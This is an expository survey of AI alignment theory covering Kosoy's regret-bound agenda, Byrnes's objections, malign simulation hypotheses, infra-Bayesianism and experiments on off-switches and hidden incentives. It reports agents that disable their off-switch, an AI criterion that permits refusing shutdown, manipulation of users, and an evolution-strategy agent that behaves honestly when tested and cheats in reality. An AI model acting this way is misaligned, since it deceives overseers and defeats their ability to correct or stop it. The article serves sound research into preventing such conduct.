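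Kosoy replies that a good explanation of behaviour must also be simple. She proposes a measure of how strongly a policy resembles that of an agent with goals. A candidate goal scores well if the policy is good at achieving it and the goal has a short description. In a simplified version, the score is the length in bits of the shortest program that would achieve the goal at least as well as the policy does, minus the length of the goal's description.

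Suppose a chess program is 10,000 bits long, the goal of winning takes 500 bits to state, and no program shorter than 8,000 bits plays as well. Winning then scores 8,000 − 500 = 7,500. The goal of doing exactly what this program does takes about 10,000 bits to state, and a program that achieves it is about as long, so it scores roughly zero. The goal of losing scores below zero, because a very short program could lose more reliably than this one.

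This answers the objection that every goal fits equally well, but it doesn't show that exactly one goal fits best. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, they must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form, adding that other versions might be true.

Kosoy also points out that the AI can presumably infer a utility function perfectly only from an ideal agent, who would leave it nothing to improve. With a real person, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively. She suggests giving the AI an advantage, such as faster computing, but has not proved that the advantage outweighs the errors.

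Some critics object that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that calling an AI safe or good already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass. Astronomers find that concept useful even though it has no exact definition, since nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun.

### Kosoy's criterion and superimitation

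Kosoy proposes that an AI should approximately maximise the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's beliefs. The AI starts from those beliefs and updates them on its own evidence, so it can reach better conclusions than she does. A user choosing between AIs would want one that meets this criterion, because it has the best expected results when judged by her own beliefs and utility function.

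Kosoy's criterion covers unlisted failures as long as the user would consider them bad. It doesn't require the AI to accept correction (corrigibility), so an AI that met it could refuse to shut down if it concluded that pressing the switch was a mistake by the user's own values. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is hard to formalise because it is not an especially natural concept, and she is relatively pessimistic about approaches based on it.

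Her proposal for meeting the criterion is *physicalist superimitation*, in which the AI pursues the user's goals more effectively than she can. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which each hypothesis describes which computations the universe is running and gives no special place to the AI's own observations. For each hypothesis, the AI's objective comes from the following steps:

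1. Detect the agents. Her measure of goal-directedness picks out the computations that behave like agents.
2. Identify the user. The AI might start up in a room with one person, who sees everything it outputs while it watches her through a camera. She is then the only agent that affects the AI, and is affected by it, so quickly and directly. If a hypothesis contains no such agent, or more than one, the AI discards it.
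3. Infer her utility function from the program that describes her behaviour.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the remaining hypotheses, using in each one the utility function of the user it contains.

These steps define what the AI should maximise, and a practical algorithm would only have to approximate it. Kosoy warns that step 2 can go badly wrong unless the designers set the threshold for detecting agents correctly and make sure that nothing else in the room counts as an agent. She compares such a failure to *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's experiment goes wrong because an insect is in the machine with him.

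A known failure mode, manipulation of the user, shaped this definition. Suppose the AI can either give the user 60% of what she wants, or persuade her to want only things it can easily provide and then give her all of them. If her later self supplies the objective, persuading her scores 100 and leaving her alone scores 60. Kosoy therefore has the AI imitate the user only as she was before it began to influence her. The AI still has plenty to learn from, because the program that describes her past self also determines what she would have done in situations she never met. Changing her now can't change the objective, but the AI might still change her for another reason, such as to stop her interfering, unless her earlier self would have objected enough.

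A proof about this objective would not need to mention manipulation, but Kosoy had to think of manipulation to write the definition. As she told Byrnes, she uses failure modes to check that she hasn't assumed a problem away. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an attack in which an AI comes to believe a malign hypothesis that it is living in somebody's simulation. This led Kosoy to identify a general flaw in AIXI, which judges how simple a hypothesis is by how easily it predicts AIXI's own observations. Physicists instead judge a theory by the simplicity of its basic laws. Kosoy notes that the flaw would matter even to someone uninterested in AI safety.

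At least one serious failure did not score badly under the 2023 version. Infra-Bayesian physicalism placed a strange constraint on values, which Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Under this constraint, the AI would ignore a user's view that some computations are bad to run, such as a detailed simulation of a suffering person. Kosoy thought this might make little difference in practice, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run such computations.

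In 2023 she described superimitation as informal. She planned to develop a rigorous model under unrealistic assumptions, then make the assumptions more realistic. In a later review, apparently written around the start of 2025, she reported a proposed solution to the monotonicity problem, which she called by far the biggest issue with the framework. She also reported substantial progress on regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses are all somewhat wrong. Finding a practical language for describing complex worlds was still very much an open problem. She did not report a formal version of superimitation.

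### The case for a short list of values

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Aran Nayebi argues that encoding all human values is intractable because it would take too much communication, and that people should agree on a smaller set of priorities instead. He considers a group of people and AIs who have to agree on a set of objectives. Each starts with its own beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are close enough. Nayebi proves a lower limit on how much they must communicate. The limit grows with both the number of objectives and the number of participants, and it holds even if the participants have unlimited computing power.

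Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that learn from a finite number of samples. When there are very many states, the samples miss some of the rare high-loss states. He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. Both results favour a small number of explicit safety values, such as the ones he gives his corrigible agent.

The lower limit is for the worst case, so it shows only that some combinations of beliefs and objectives require this much communication. It also assumes that the participants reach agreement by exchanging messages about each objective. In superimitation, the AI would instead infer a single utility function from one user's behaviour. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups of people as an exercise for the reader, and Nayebi's result suggests that this extension could be difficult.

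## Can a capable learner's performance be proved before its goals are?

Even if Kosoy had an objective under which every serious failure scored badly, she would still need a learning algorithm with a proven regret bound. Byrnes thinks nobody can prove such a bound for a learner capable enough to matter without first proving that the learner has the right goals. If he is right, the implicit approach saves no work, because its proof must begin with the hardest part of the explicit approach.

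### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made this argument in comments to Kosoy and then at greater length in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. It has four steps:

1. Inventing useful new concepts takes a learner that plans and sets subgoals in its own thinking.
2. Such a learner may come to pursue something other than its objective.
3. If it does, it will not reliably score well on the objective.
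4. Any proof that it scores well must therefore contain what he calls "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned".

To motivate the first step, Byrnes imagines a world where nobody has thought of informational entropy, so an AI can't learn the concept from people. One AI might never find it, and would make worse predictions about things like communication protocols. Another might start with a prior that covers every possible way of conceptualising the world and use data to rule out the bad ones. A third might work more like a researcher, noticing a suggestive pattern, deciding to pursue it, and learning from experience which lines of thought are useful. Byrnes thinks only the third kind can reach human level in practice.

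He calls its way of learning "RL-on-thoughts", meaning reinforcement learning that rewards the system's own thoughts. It resembles learning a video game, since each thought opens up many others and the learner often finds out only later whether an early one was worthwhile. An AI helping to design microscopes might suspect that some branch of mathematics is relevant to lenses and make studying it a subgoal. The same ability would let it work out that it will understand microscopes better if nobody switches it off.

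Byrnes describes two ways such a learner could end up with the wrong goal. Training may produce a planner inside a neural network without anyone choosing its goal. Or programmers may write the planner but let the AI learn its own model of the world from data. They then have to connect the intended goal to something in that unlabeled model, and the methods for doing this are imperfect. He thinks the human brain works in this second way. Genes steer it with signals about things like blood sugar and social status, but people end up with goals like getting out of debt.

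Byrnes's example for the last step is an ontological crisis, in which an agent's picture of the world changes. Suppose that agents of a certain kind keep their goal through such a change only if they have a special component that carries it over to the new picture. A regret bound for all agents of that kind would be false, because those without the component would score badly. A true theorem can cover only agents that have it, so the proof must address the component and, he argues, the problem it solves.

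He concludes that either nobody will prove a performance guarantee for human-level learners, or the guarantee will apply only to algorithms with many features designed for alignment. In the second case, he thinks the guarantee would be irrelevant, because whoever proved Lemma 1 would already have solved the alignment problem.

### Subgoals without a lemma about goals

Byrnes had pictured Kosoy's AI as working through an enormous prior by "dumb process of elimination". Kosoy first replies that he is mixing up algorithms and desiderata. The desideratum specifies only how good the results must be. A powerful AI does need a rich space of hypotheses, she says, but it doesn't have to store them all. It might start with rough hypotheses and add detail as it learns.

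This shows that she doesn't assume a primitive learner, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's four steps, because someone still has to find an algorithm that meets the desideratum. Byrnes compares her move to writing "the AGI will be safe" as a desideratum. He objects only if she also claims that finding the algorithm isn't a safety problem. Kosoy says she never claimed this. She thinks much of the progress can come from research that isn't specific to safety, and says she would work on it herself if somebody had already defined "safe" precisely. Some learning theorists with no special interest in catastrophic risk do work on it. The aim of TTIC's 2026 workshop *Learning in an Agentic World* was to explore guarantees for learning with and from agents.

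Kosoy and Byrnes agree on the first step. Kosoy told Byrnes that she is trying to formalise exactly this reward-driven thinking, and that it doesn't invalidate her approach. Liu and Van Der Schaar (2025), who are not part of the dispute, argue similarly in *Position* that agents can improve themselves effectively only if they can evaluate and adapt how they learn.

One objection to the step is that an AI could learn new concepts by imitating people, including the way they learn, without developing goals of its own. Byrnes, who published the post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* in March 2026, thinks a system trained by imitation can reproduce what a person works out in seconds but not what takes weeks or months. An opponent replied that better algorithms could imitate people faithfully for longer. Kosoy's argument doesn't depend on who is right, because she accepts that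 a capable learner has to direct its own thinking.

She does not accept that subgoals require the proof to discuss goals. In her model, the states of the world are the leaves of a tree, and changes higher up the tree happen more slowly. For example, the position of a robot in a research institute consists of its building, its room and its spot in that room. The robot changes spots in seconds, rooms in minutes and buildings in hours. Each way of behaving inside a building produces a stable pattern of time spent in its rooms, and a planner that chooses between buildings can treat each pattern as a single action. "Spend the morning in the optics lab" is then a subgoal, which the robot sets because it raises the overall score.

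With 100 buildings, 100 rooms in each and 100 spots in each room, the robot has a million positions, but each planning problem it solves involves only 100 options. If the rooms share a few standard layouts, it can also reuse most of its solutions. Kosoy expects that an agent could plan in such a world far faster than one would expect from the number of states, and that no step of the proof would need a lemma about the algorithm picking "aligned" goals.

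This is a good answer to the claim that subgoals as such are the problem, but it is less convincing about the learner Byrnes has in mind. Kosoy's robot derives each subgoal anew from the objective, while Byrnes's learner picks up habits of thought because they worked before, and those habits can persist after they stop being useful. Kosoy says only that she hopes an agent could efficiently learn the tree itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a formal language for such hierarchies, compositional polytope-MDPs, in which an agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the world's description. It lists regret bounds for learning in that language as future research.

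### Can a learner with the wrong goal satisfy the bound?

A system with the wrong goal may score well because it expects people to retrain it otherwise. Such a system is not a counterexample to the implicit approach, though it makes Byrnes's third step look doubtful at first. As long as its hidden goal never lowers its score on a good objective, it causes no serious failure. If the goal does lower the score, regret rises, and a strong enough bound excludes the system.

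A weak bound does allow a learner to perform well for a long time and then fail. If total regret after $T$ runs is at most $\sqrt T$, a learner can lose 1,000 points over a million runs. It could work perfectly for 999,000 runs and score nothing on the last thousand. But if it has done permanent damage and can never score again, its regret grows by 1 on every further run while the limit grows by only about 0.0005, so it breaks the bound on the next run. A bound on expected regret that holds for every $T$ therefore gives permanent disasters of this kind a probability of zero, whatever goal might have led to them. This also makes the bound hard to prove, as the two tiny worlds with traps showed.

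Byrnes's third step is therefore nearly right. A learner whose goals lead to serious failures can't satisfy a strong bound on a good objective. Kosoy relies on this when she infers safety from performance.

### What Lemma 1 would have to say

Kosoy replies to the fourth step that she doesn't understand what Lemma 1 is if it isn't some kind of performance guarantee. If it is one, Byrnes is saying that she must prove a performance guarantee before she can prove a performance guarantee.

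Byrnes answers by defining alignment for a learner that builds a model of the world, flags some things in it as goals and makes plans to achieve them. The learner is aligned if the flagged things correspond to maximising the objective, or come as close to this as anything in its model does, and if this stays true as the model improves. The definition doesn't involve a score, though he concedes that it might turn out to be mathematically equivalent to a claim about long-run performance. Even then, he says, somebody has to prove one of the two directly and derive the other from it. He expects the direct proof to be about goals, because he thinks that alignment will depend on special features of the algorithm and that only reasoning about goals could show that those features work.

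His definition isn't circular, but the ontological-crisis example doesn't establish what form the proof must take. A proof has to use whatever makes its theorem true, but it doesn't have to describe the failure that would otherwise occur. Kosoy's 2019 theorem would be false without its rule for delegating to a human advisor. She discusses the rule at length in her proof but never describes any particular trap. A component that carries goals from one world-model to another might likewise appear in a proof as a condition on how much performance an agent can lose when it revises its model.

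Byrnes also said he had trouble imagining how regret bounds could cover a learner that discovers new concepts, when nobody knows in advance what the concepts look like, how many there are or how hard they are to find. Kosoy replied that someone who proves a theorem about all $x$ need not picture every value of $x$. Similarly, the programmers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, couldn't anticipate the strategies it found. A proof therefore doesn't have to list the concepts, but how hard they are to find still matters. In the password game, no learner can do well until it has guessed the password, so no useful theorem about learning speed covers all such worlds. The proof needs a condition that separates concepts a learner can find from those it can only guess.

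Kosoy thinks such a condition exists because powerful learners exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so human brains and deep learning must be good at some particular class of hypotheses. Since they cope with so many different tasks, she expects that class to have a simple mathematical description. When Byrnes pointed out that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo, she answered that the point of research is to get things we don't yet have. She granted that a literal guarantee for the brain would be very hard to prove, since the brain may not cleanly implement any algorithm.

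The success of brains supports Kosoy's belief that general learning has a theory, but gives much less support to her belief that this theory will deliver safety without a separate argument about goals. Brains show that a general learner can become very good at pursuing *something*, but the implicit approach needs a learner that does well on the objective its designer chose. By that standard the brain's record is mixed, since people use contraceptives despite having evolved to leave descendants.

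Neither of them has shown what a proof for a capable learner would look like, and Byrnes offers his view as a hunch. His strongest argument is that a learner's goals affect its score, so some part of the proof has to control them. He has given no compelling reason why that part of the proof must be written in terms of goals.

The practical difference may be smaller than the argument suggests. Byrnes told Kosoy that if people could build a safe AI that invents concepts at a superhuman level, they would have solved nearly the whole problem, because they could switch it off and extract its ideas to use in safety research. Kosoy answered "Maybe?", unsure whether anyone could read the concepts of a superhuman system.

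Byrnes has not become more hopeful since 2021. In December 2025, he wrote in *My AGI safety research* that people should expect brain-like AGI to scheme against them unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes also expects today's language models to level off before they become truly dangerous, and the real threat to come from more brain-like learners. If that forecast is wrong, the learners that need a proof may be large language models, which his account of RL-on-thoughts may fit less well.

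### Inner misalignment as a malign hypothesis

Kosoy treats inner misalignment as the presence of malign hypotheses in the learner's prior, because a hypothesis can describe an agent with goals. If the learner comes to trust such a hypothesis, that agent can influence what the learner does. Kosoy calls an AI *epistemically aligned* if its prior beliefs are close enough to its user's. She argues that this implies inner alignment, since the AI would not settle on a hypothesis that the user would reject.

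In his simulation argument, Paul Christiano shows how a malign hypothesis could outweigh the true one. AIXI gives more weight to hypotheses that describe its observations more briefly. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to state the laws of physics and 300 more to pick out one AI's camera in the universe. Suppose also that beings in another universe, with equally simple laws, want to influence important decisions, so they simulate the AIs that make them. Because they simulate so few AIs, it might take only 200 bits to pick out this one. The simulation hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter than the true one, so it starts with $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight. It makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis until the beings have something to gain from a false prediction.

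A 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, describes how an AI that imitates a person could be protected from malign models of her. Like the cautious imitator in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, the AI asks her what to do when plausible models of her disagree. If the true model is among them, anything she would have been unlikely to cause remains unlikely when the AI acts, whatever the malign models predict.

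In the discussion below the post, Christiano asked how often the AI would have to ask. Kosoy sketched an answer for a person who always behaves predictably and chooses between two actions. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and $\epsilon$ an upper limit on the combined weight of all malign ones. The AI acts on its own if the hypotheses favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than $\epsilon$, or if no hypothesis favours the other action. Otherwise it asks. The malign hypotheses together weigh too little to make the AI take a bad action without asking first.

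At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Once the total has fallen to around $\epsilon$, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, and none weighs less than $\delta$. The number of questions is therefore roughly

$$\log\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is one in a million, this comes to about a thousand questions. If malign hypotheses outweigh the truth by a factor of $2^{100}$, as in the simulation example, the AI would need to ask about $10^{30}$ questions. Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio that large or larger. For people who behave partly at random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of the ratio, so the thousand questions would become a million.

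This sketch bears on the dispute about Lemma 1. It never specifies the goals or method of attack behind a malign hypothesis, so in that respect it fits Kosoy's picture of a proof. But it assumes that the prior doesn't favor malign hypotheses over the true one by too much, and defending that assumption requires thinking about malign agents. Kosoy also assumed, without proof, that an AI whose hypotheses are all benign is safe.

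Christiano raised a further problem for modern AI. Keeping many hypotheses and checking whether they agree takes a lot of computation, and efficient algorithms probably run just one most of the time. A neural network trained in the usual way is one model, so there is no second model whose disagreement could trigger a question. Kosoy replied that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses, and suggested, among other things, training a population of networks from different starting points.

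### A change of framework

Kosoy first proposed changing the prior so that a hypothesis would lose less weight for picking out the AI's camera. Christiano found this frightening, because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy was more optimistic, arguing that a bias in the prior usually favours attackers who share that bias, and that they would aim at the wrong universes.

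*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, gave the more radical answer later in 2021. It set out the theory that superimitation relies on. The theory's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses them to determine which computations the universe is running. The agent then looks for itself among those computations.

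Under AIXI's way of weighing hypotheses, an AI gives more weight than the user it is watching to the hypothesis of living in a simulation, because simulators would take more interest in the AI. The new framework might reduce this difference, because anyone who simulates the AI's surroundings must also simulate the user. The user should then expect to be in that simulation too and give the hypothesis similar weight. Kosoy conjectures that two such agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

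A proof of this conjecture would be a version of Lemma 1 that never mentions the AI's goals. The conjecture is still unproved, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges weak points. Simulators might fool the AI with a copy of the user so crude that the real user wouldn't recognise herself in it. Kosoy suggests that the AI could count such copies as the user. It is also unclear whether people reason like the agents in the theory.

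### Worlds that match no hypothesis

Almost every guarantee so far has assumed realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. No real AI can satisfy that assumption exactly, because the world contains the computer the AI runs on, so a full model of the world would have to include itself. Predicting other agents causes the same problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, the simulation never ends. An agent must also be able to calculate what its hypotheses imply, which rules out most realistic descriptions of the world.

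One remedy is to accept a hypothesis that is merely close to the truth. If $d$ measures how far the best hypothesis is from the true world, researchers look for bounds of the form

$$\text{regret after }T\text{ steps}\le f(T)+C\,d\,T,$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$ and $C$ is a constant. The second term never averages out. With $C\,d=0.02$, average regret may stay at 0.02 forever. If each step is a complete run and tampering costs 0.5, the limit on tampering can't fall below 4%, however long the agent learns.

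*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis leave out whatever it can't predict. In her example, the world is an endless sequence of bits and the hypothesis is only that every odd bit is zero. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy this, including ones in which the even bits follow no computable rule. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected score across the set. Suppose it can bet either that the next odd bit is zero, to win 1, or that the next even bit is one, to win 3. The lowest expected score is 1 for the first bet and 0 for the second, so the agent takes the first. Realizability now requires only that some hypothesis be right about what it covers.

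The weaker assumption weakens safety proofs. Regret now measures the gap to the score that the best policy could *guarantee*, and the actual environment may allow a higher score than the worst case. As with the Hippocratic principle, an agent whose honest work beats the benchmark can sometimes tamper without any regret. A bound on this regret therefore limits tampering only to the extent that honest work earns no more than the guaranteed score.

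In 2021 Byrnes preferred a different remedy, which treats hypotheses as traders in a prediction market, each betting only on the questions it covers. He thought this was closer to how the brain works and worried that infra-Bayesianism might take too much computing power. Kosoy objected that such markets only produce forecasts, whereas her theory also covers agents that act. In her later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she reports that Appel's work connects the two approaches.

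That work became *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which Kosoy announced in April 2025. In its setting, each hypothesis links every decision to a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and any distribution in the set may occur, including the worst one for the agent. The paper's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn at a rate given by some power of time. The paper makes progress on realizability and improves earlier bounds for two simple kinds of problem. It does not address computational efficiency, so it doesn't show whether a practical algorithm could achieve such bounds in a complicated world.

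In June 2025 Kosoy announced *Ambiguous Online Learning*, about a learner that may give several answers at once. A forecaster, for example, might say "rain or snow", which counts as correct if one of them happens and the true hypothesis allowed both. The paper shows that, for any class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best learner must make in $N$ rounds is constant, grows as $\sqrt N$, or is proportional to $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner only predicts, so it can't fall into a trap or touch a switch. Kosoy regarded the result as a preliminary step towards a practical language for describing complex worlds. As of May 2026, her list of posts showed no newer paper.

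### Agents that learn by running computations

Kosoy formalizes RL-on-thoughts as the *metacognitive agent*, which can run any program and observe the output, as well as act on the outside world. It can therefore explore mathematics and its own planning, forming beliefs about what computations will produce and using what it finds to improve how it learns. It needs a theory like infra-Bayesianism because no computable hypothesis can be right about every program.

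In the model, thinking is safer than acting because Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm. The agent can therefore try out computations freely and learn from mistakes before it acts on the outside world. The assumption is reasonable for most programs, but it sets aside much of what Byrnes fears, that the thinking itself might produce something with its own aims. Kosoy acknowledges the danger, noting that a program could exploit a hardware flaw and that an agent too sure its computations are harmless might simulate a malign agent that then escapes.

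Results for simpler cases are encouraging. Algorithms can work out the rules of an unknown finite-state machine if they can test it on chosen inputs and get a counterexample whenever they guess wrong. The number of tests grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to build on this, but Kosoy wrote in her later review that an in-depth analysis of metacognitive agents was still pending. UK AISI lists a performance bound for agents with "an internal compute channel" among the questions on which it knows of no prior work. So the bound at the centre of Byrnes and Kosoy's dispute does not yet exist for the kind of learner they agree is needed.

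### Large neural networks

Kosoy claims that any algorithm that deserves to be called reinforcement learning must have average regret that shrinks towards zero, relative to *some* natural prior, as it plans further ahead. She believes this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret shrinks. Her evidence includes a theorem by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with smooth enough components could express. But the theorem covers learning from a fixed set of examples, and today's large models have many more layers.

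Kosoy's claim can't support a safety argument without the prior and the rate. The rate determines how much harm the system may do while it learns, and a network could satisfy the claim yet take longer than the age of the universe to become safe. The prior determines which worlds the guarantee covers and how much weight malign hypotheses have.

Theorists have also proved *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. Some of these are informative even for large language models, but they apply only when both sets of data come from the same source. If a bound limits a network's errors to 1% of cases, and its off-switch comes up in 0.1% of cases, the network could be wrong every time the switch comes up and still satisfy the bound. Once the network acts on its own, its choices also affect what it sees next, so those cases may become far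 more common than they were in training.

UK AISI also points out that continuing to train a system while it is in use reduces the mismatch between training and deployment, but gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors can still occur. It says it is an open problem how to get guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, and cites Kosoy's candidate languages as possible starting points. Kosoy thinks deep learning may already approximate the practical prior she is looking for. But she doesn't prioritise the theory of deep learning in her programme, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before it is safe.

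A developer might instead train a network first and try to verify it afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safe behaviour of a sufficiently expressive AGI, and that self-modification creates further limits. Such a result doesn't rule out Kosoy's programme, which aims to design the learner and its proof together. Similarly, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, yet programmers routinely write programs together with a proof that they stop. Training produces a network without any such proof, so verifying today's systems still involves the difficulty of checking an unfamiliar program.

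## Do agents trained on the same objective treat an off-switch alike?

Large neural networks have no regret bounds strong enough to support a safety argument, so it would help if a good objective made a system safe regardless of the algorithm pursuing it. Researchers have tested this by giving different algorithms the same reward and comparing how they treat an off-switch.

### One reward, two learning rules

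*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an early example, a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outdoors. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot loses reward with each shutdown, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner still wants the boxes brought in.

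Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as an override, in which a separate policy chooses the agent's actions for a while. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if it nevertheless learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Formally,

$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to time $t$, including interruptions. $V^{*}$ is the best score still available if no more interruptions occur, and $V^{\pi}$ is the score the agent's own policy would get in that case.

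Their two-action example has a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action $b$ earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action $a$ again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns nothing. Starting from state 1 without interruptions, always taking $a$ is worth 2 and always taking $b$ is worth 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time in state 2, always choosing $a$ is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that accounts for interruptions does better by taking $b$ and staying in state 1, where the operator never interrupts it.

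Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, would both learn to take $a$ if nobody interrupted them. Each keeps a table of what every action is worth in every state. After each step, it updates the table using the reward plus the discounted value of the next action. Q-learning uses the *best* next action in its table, while Sarsa uses the one that was taken. When the operator forces $b$ in state 2, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for entering state 2 and learns to avoid it. Q-learning still values $a$ in state 1 at 2, compared with 1.9 for taking $b$ once and $a$ afterwards, so it keeps going to state 2.

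Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it updates its table with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced. The proofs assume a finite world without traps, in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The operator therefore can't interrupt with certainty from the start, and the proofs give no limit on how long the learning takes. They also guarantee only that the agent is indifferent to being interrupted. Such an agent has no reason to break its switch to prevent interruptions, but it might still break the switch if it were in the way.

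Unlike Sarsa, Q-learning is safely interruptible, but it earns less reward when the operator always interrupts in state 2. Its policy is then worth at most 1.5 from state 1, while Sarsa's is worth 1.8. Sarsa would therefore do better under a regret bound based on the rewards the agents actually receive. Safe interruptibility is also a condition on performance, but it compares the agent with the best policy for a world without interruptions, and someone has to think about the off-switch to choose that comparison.

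### When something overrides the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any case where the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, for example because of a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. In an ordinary Markov decision process, several standard ways of stating the goal of reinforcement learning lead to the same optimal behaviour. Langlois and Everitt prove that these can lead to different behaviour once something modifies the agent's actions.

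They trained agents with four algorithms on three small tasks. Virtual Sarsa updates its table using an action from its own policy, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that took place. Another of the four, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward.

In the off-switch task, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables the switch. In the whisky task, drinking earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. In the third task, a flawed reward gives one point more for cheating than for doing the job properly. The agent can work in a simulation or in reality. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation and aborts the real job if it cheats there. Doing the real job properly earns 2 points.

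| Algorithm | Disables the switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the flawed reward | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in reality and is stopped | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to cheat in reality and is stopped | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Is honest when tested and cheats in reality | 3 |

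The results for the flawed reward were the same in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward and was the only algorithm that deceived its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low scores, because their open cheating shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

To predict how an agent will treat an off-switch, we need to know exactly which equation its algorithm solves. Researchers had previously suspected that the agent's behaviour depended on whether its algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. But Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still treats the switch as Q-learning does.

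Ignoring interference has a drawback, as the whisky example shows. An algorithm that doesn't account for the off-switch also doesn't account for being drunk, and it would ignore damage to its own motors in the same way. The algorithm can't distinguish the whisky from the off-switch on its own, but Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get both cases right by treating the whisky as part of the world and the supervisor as an override.

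### Incentives that a change in training reveals

A news service that scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks wants better predictions, but the recommender could also raise its score by making users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive like this *hidden* if an algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. They show that a change to the algorithm can reveal the incentive, so that the algorithm would learn to act on it.

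In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but reduces the next reward by a full point. The designers want an agent that maximizes only its current reward, since such an agent has no incentive to change the world for later gain. That agent should always defect, so an agent that mostly cooperates fails the test.

A simple learner passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same, but agents trained in large populations often failed the test by cooperating. Cooperators earn more over time, so the replacement step tends to copy them.

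Q-learning also failed without a population, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeats its last action, so it mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −0.5. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting. An algorithm can therefore be safely interruptible and still act on an incentive its designers meant to hide.

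In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but changed the users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. Moving them greatly reduced the failures in the small tests but did not work in the news simulation.

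### A theorem that most machine learning is safe

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* that most machine learning in use is free of *strategic* misalignment, in which a learner changes the world to maximise its reward. They distinguish this from the unintended side effects that any technology can have.

Their definition starts with a learner in a *buffered environment*, such as a simulator. A verifier checks whether the sequence of states there is acceptable to humans. The learner is non-strategic if its final policy produces acceptable sequences with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that learning from a fixed set of examples meets this condition. The learner's answers don't affect which examples come up, and the verifier checks only the examples. So if the examples are acceptable, every possible learner passes.

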